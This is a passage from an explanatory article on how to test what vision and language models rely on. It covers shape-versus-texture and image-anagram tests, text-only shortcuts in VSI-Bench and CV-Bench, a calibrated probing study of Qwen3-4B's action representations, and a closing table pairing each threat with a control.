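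A model that used the pieces but ignored their arrangement would give the same answer to both pictures, so it would always get at least one wrong. The pictures are like the captions "cat on mat" and "mat on cat", which contain the same words in a different order. Losing the ability to recognise textures can raise a model's shape bias, but it can't raise this score.

A transformer trained on category labels scored 24%, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on captions, scored 78%. Their accuracy on ImageNet was almost the same (76% and 75%). ResNet-50 scored 17%. Training on repainted photographs greatly increased shape bias but hardly changed this score. Adversarial training, which teaches networks to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images, had the same effect.

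Kim and colleagues reached a similar result about adversarial training with a different test, which shows outlines and textures in separate images. If r_i is the rank of the correct category in the network's list of guesses for image i, their score for each cue is

sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/r_i

The correct category scores 1 if it is the network's first guess and 1/2 if it is the second. Adversarial training raised the networks' shape bias in the original conflict test, but it didn't increase their sensitivity to either cue on the new images. Two different tests therefore suggest that a higher shape bias doesn't necessarily mean better recognition of shapes.

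Kim and colleagues' comparison between the two cues is less informative. ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 in the conflict test to 0.49 in theirs, but the balance depends partly on which categories they chose. They took outlines from objects with especially distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and textures from objects with especially distinctive textures, such as strawberries.

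New patterns appear where two pieces of an anagram meet, and a network could use these patterns instead of the whole arrangement. Doshi and colleagues checked this with BagNets, networks that only combine evidence from small areas, at most 33 pixels wide, which can cross a border between pieces. BagNets recognise 41 to 61% of ImageNet photographs but scored 1 to 6% on the anagrams, so the patterns at the borders don't seem to be enough to solve them.

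An intervention on DINOv2, which scored 61%, supports the same conclusion. Preventing each image patch from exchanging information with patches more than one or two places away sharply reduced the score, especially when done in the middle layers. Blocking exchange with the nearest patches had little effect. This is the best evidence in the dispute that some networks use the arrangement of parts. It shows what they can do with arrangement when nothing else distinguishes the pictures, but not how much they rely on it in ordinary photographs.

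### Answering without the image

A model may also get its answers from the question, as with the coordinates in the text of 3DCueBench. In CV-Bench, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one. In VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130 questions about videos of rooms, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2".

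The usual check is to give a model the questions without the images. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, point out that this shows what the model already knows, but not what it could learn from patterns in the questions. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the test questions into five parts.
2. Train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them.
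3. Score it on the fifth, then repeat until every part has served as the test.
4. Subtract the score that the same model gets without this training.

| Benchmark | Text-only score before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar (chosen to require images) | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU (university-level subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 |

On the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench, the untrained model scored 25.5, close to its score on MMStar. Training then raised that score by 13.6 points but the MMStar score by only 5.4, so the usual blind test would have missed the difference. On MMMU, by contrast, training on the questions barely helped the text-only model, but GPT-4o scored 52.3% on the multiple-choice ones without the images, presumably from general knowledge.

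Such patterns can make training look more successful than it is. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video, but also by 18.8 points without it. They then removed 54% of the test questions, mainly those whose answers were easy to guess from statistical patterns, and called the rest VSI-Bench-Debiased.

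| Trained LLaVA-Video-7B | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4 on average, so the improvement depends on which questions Brown and colleagues removed. However, their removal also changed the mix of questions, taking out 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Removing questions could also create new patterns. For example, if most questions with the answer "2" disappear, "not 2" becomes a good guess. Brown and colleagues did not repeat their analysis on the reduced set, but they recommend doing so for any refined version.

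A low score from a blind (text-only) model doesn't rule out shortcuts in the image. Such a model can't use the rule that objects higher in the image are farther away, because it has no access to the image. A model given the video may also use it and reach the same answer that the statistics suggest, so a high blind score doesn't prove that the video went unused.

### Pictures unlike the training data

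Almost every test in this dispute alters images, so a network may fail because the images look strange. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks did poorly with silhouettes and line drawings, and turned to style transfer partly because the repainted images look more like natural ones. But repainted images are also strange to networks. ResNet-50 had the right category in its top five guesses for 93% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 16% of the repainted ones.

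The best control applies the same alteration but leaves the cues in agreement. The 80 pictures that Geirhos and colleagues left out would work, since they went through style transfer but have, for example, both the shape and the texture of a cat. If a network fails on those too, its failures on the other pictures are weak evidence about its use of shape and texture. For shuffled photographs, the equivalent control would leave the pieces in place but add artificial borders around them.

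Familiarity with altered images can also make a network look better. Burgert and colleagues note that some modern training methods, such as blanking out random squares, resemble their alterations. ResNet-50's better results after modern training may therefore come partly from training on broken-up images.

### When a test cannot decide

When a test has few questions, a result no better than chance is weak evidence that a model can't do the task. Suppose a model's true accuracy on cue-conflicting questions is 60%, where guessing would give 50%. With 50 questions, a one-sided test at the usual 5% level requires at least 32 correct answers, and the model has a 34% chance of reaching that. With 200 questions, the threshold is 113, and the model has about an 86% chance of reaching it.

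Small samples are not the only reason a test can mislead. In *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps* (August 2026), Yang investigated whether a language model represents an action as a reusable operation on its activations. Qwen3-4B read about containers that were empty or held one of four colours, and about actions such as filling one with red. These are states rather than locations, but here too the activations might instead follow the wording.

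Yang fitted a linear map from the activation before an action to the activation after it, then tested the map on containers left out of the fit. The error was

‖A(h) − h′‖ / ‖h′ − h‖

where h is the activation before the action, h′ the one after it, and A(h) the prediction. Predicting no change gives an error of 1. Before the main tests, Yang set the passing score at an error below 0.50 for each of five actions in three datasets.

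At layer 28, the average error was 0.519, and only 4 of the 15 cases passed. All 15 would have failed with a limit of 0.40 and passed with a limit of 0.58. After seeing the results, Yang refitted the maps with additional data, and 14 or 15 of the cases passed, depending on how the fit weighted the examples. Yang reports this but keeps the original verdict, "not supported". Fixing a threshold in advance prevents a researcher from choosing the one that gives the preferred answer, but the threshold could still be poorly chosen. The errors are therefore more informative than the verdict when so many are close to the limit.

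The maps also failed a test of composition, and the refitting didn't fix this. If filling a container with red and then blue amounts to two operations in turn, applying the two maps in turn should predict the final activation. Doing so gave an error of 0.81, compared with 0.44 for a map fitted directly to both actions.

A negative result is informative only if the test would have detected the operation had it existed. Yang therefore ran the test on an artificial system with known operations, and it recovered them almost perfectly. Yang also checked whether deliberately distorted versions of this system would fail the test, as they should. The most strongly distorted versions failed in 23 of 30 cases, one short of the 24 Yang had required, which makes passing the test weaker evidence.

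Layer 4 looked better, with an average error of 0.299 and all 15 cases passing. But at so early a layer, the activation might just reflect the latest colour word in the text. Yang tried three ways to find out:

- On texts whose last colour word was not the container's current state, a probe for the state was right only 24 to 27% of the time, slightly above the 18 to 22% it reached with shuffled labels. Yang had required 80%.
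- Inserting 64 irrelevant tokens before the question raised the error of the maps from 0.299 to 0.434, and no dataset passed for all five actions.
- Maps based only on the input vectors of the last 16 tokens did not pass for all actions either.

The first two results count against a robust code for the container's state, while the third counts against a simple explanation based on words. Yang labels the question "lexical role unresolved". Interventions at this layer had no detectable effect on the answers, but interventions at layer 28 changed them, so good geometric scores and causal influence occurred at different depths.

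Yang also separates a failed test from one that never took place. Yang planned to test whether an opposite action reverses the first, which requires the model to follow the story. With the best prompt, it did so only 49% of the time, below the required 80%, so Yang reports "not tested". Without that label, readers could easily have mistaken the model's failure to follow the story for evidence that its activations lack a reverse operation.

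### Threats and controls

The table pairs each threat with a control. It includes the random labels, untrained networks and held-out regions that researchers use to check probes.

| Threat | Control | What a failed control would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The surface cue still contains layout, as in a texture made of clocks | Show the surface cue alone and check whether people or models can recognise shapes in it | Following this cue is not evidence of ignoring layout |
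| One cue is easier to recognise than the other | Test each cue separately | The preference may reflect how clear the cues are |
| A ratio hides poor recognition of both cues | Report shape and texture answers as shares of all trials | If both shares are low, the ratio describes only a few unusual answers |
| Two alterations remove different amounts of information | Compare several methods and strengths, with damage measured on separate images | If the order of the losses changes, the test does not show which cue matters more |
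| The question gives away the answer | Train a text-only model on other questions from the same test | If its score rises, part of a good score may require no image |
| The altered input is unlike the training data | Apply the same alteration with the cues in agreement | If accuracy still falls, the alteration itself may cause the errors |
| A probe succeeds without a learned layout | Use random labels, an untrained network and held-out regions | The probe's accuracy may come from memorising labels, from the raw input or from similar neighbouring items |
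| The representation follows the wording | Use texts in which the latest relevant word gives the wrong answer | If the probe fails, its success on ordinary texts is not evidence of more than wording |
| The test misses a structure that exists | Run it on a system with a known structure | A negative result for the model is uninformative |
| The test accepts a structure that is wrong | Run it on deliberately distorted versions | A positive result for the model is weak evidence |
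| The researcher chooses the threshold after seeing the results | Fix it in advance and report the scores themselves | If the verdict changes with small changes to the threshold, the result is borderline |
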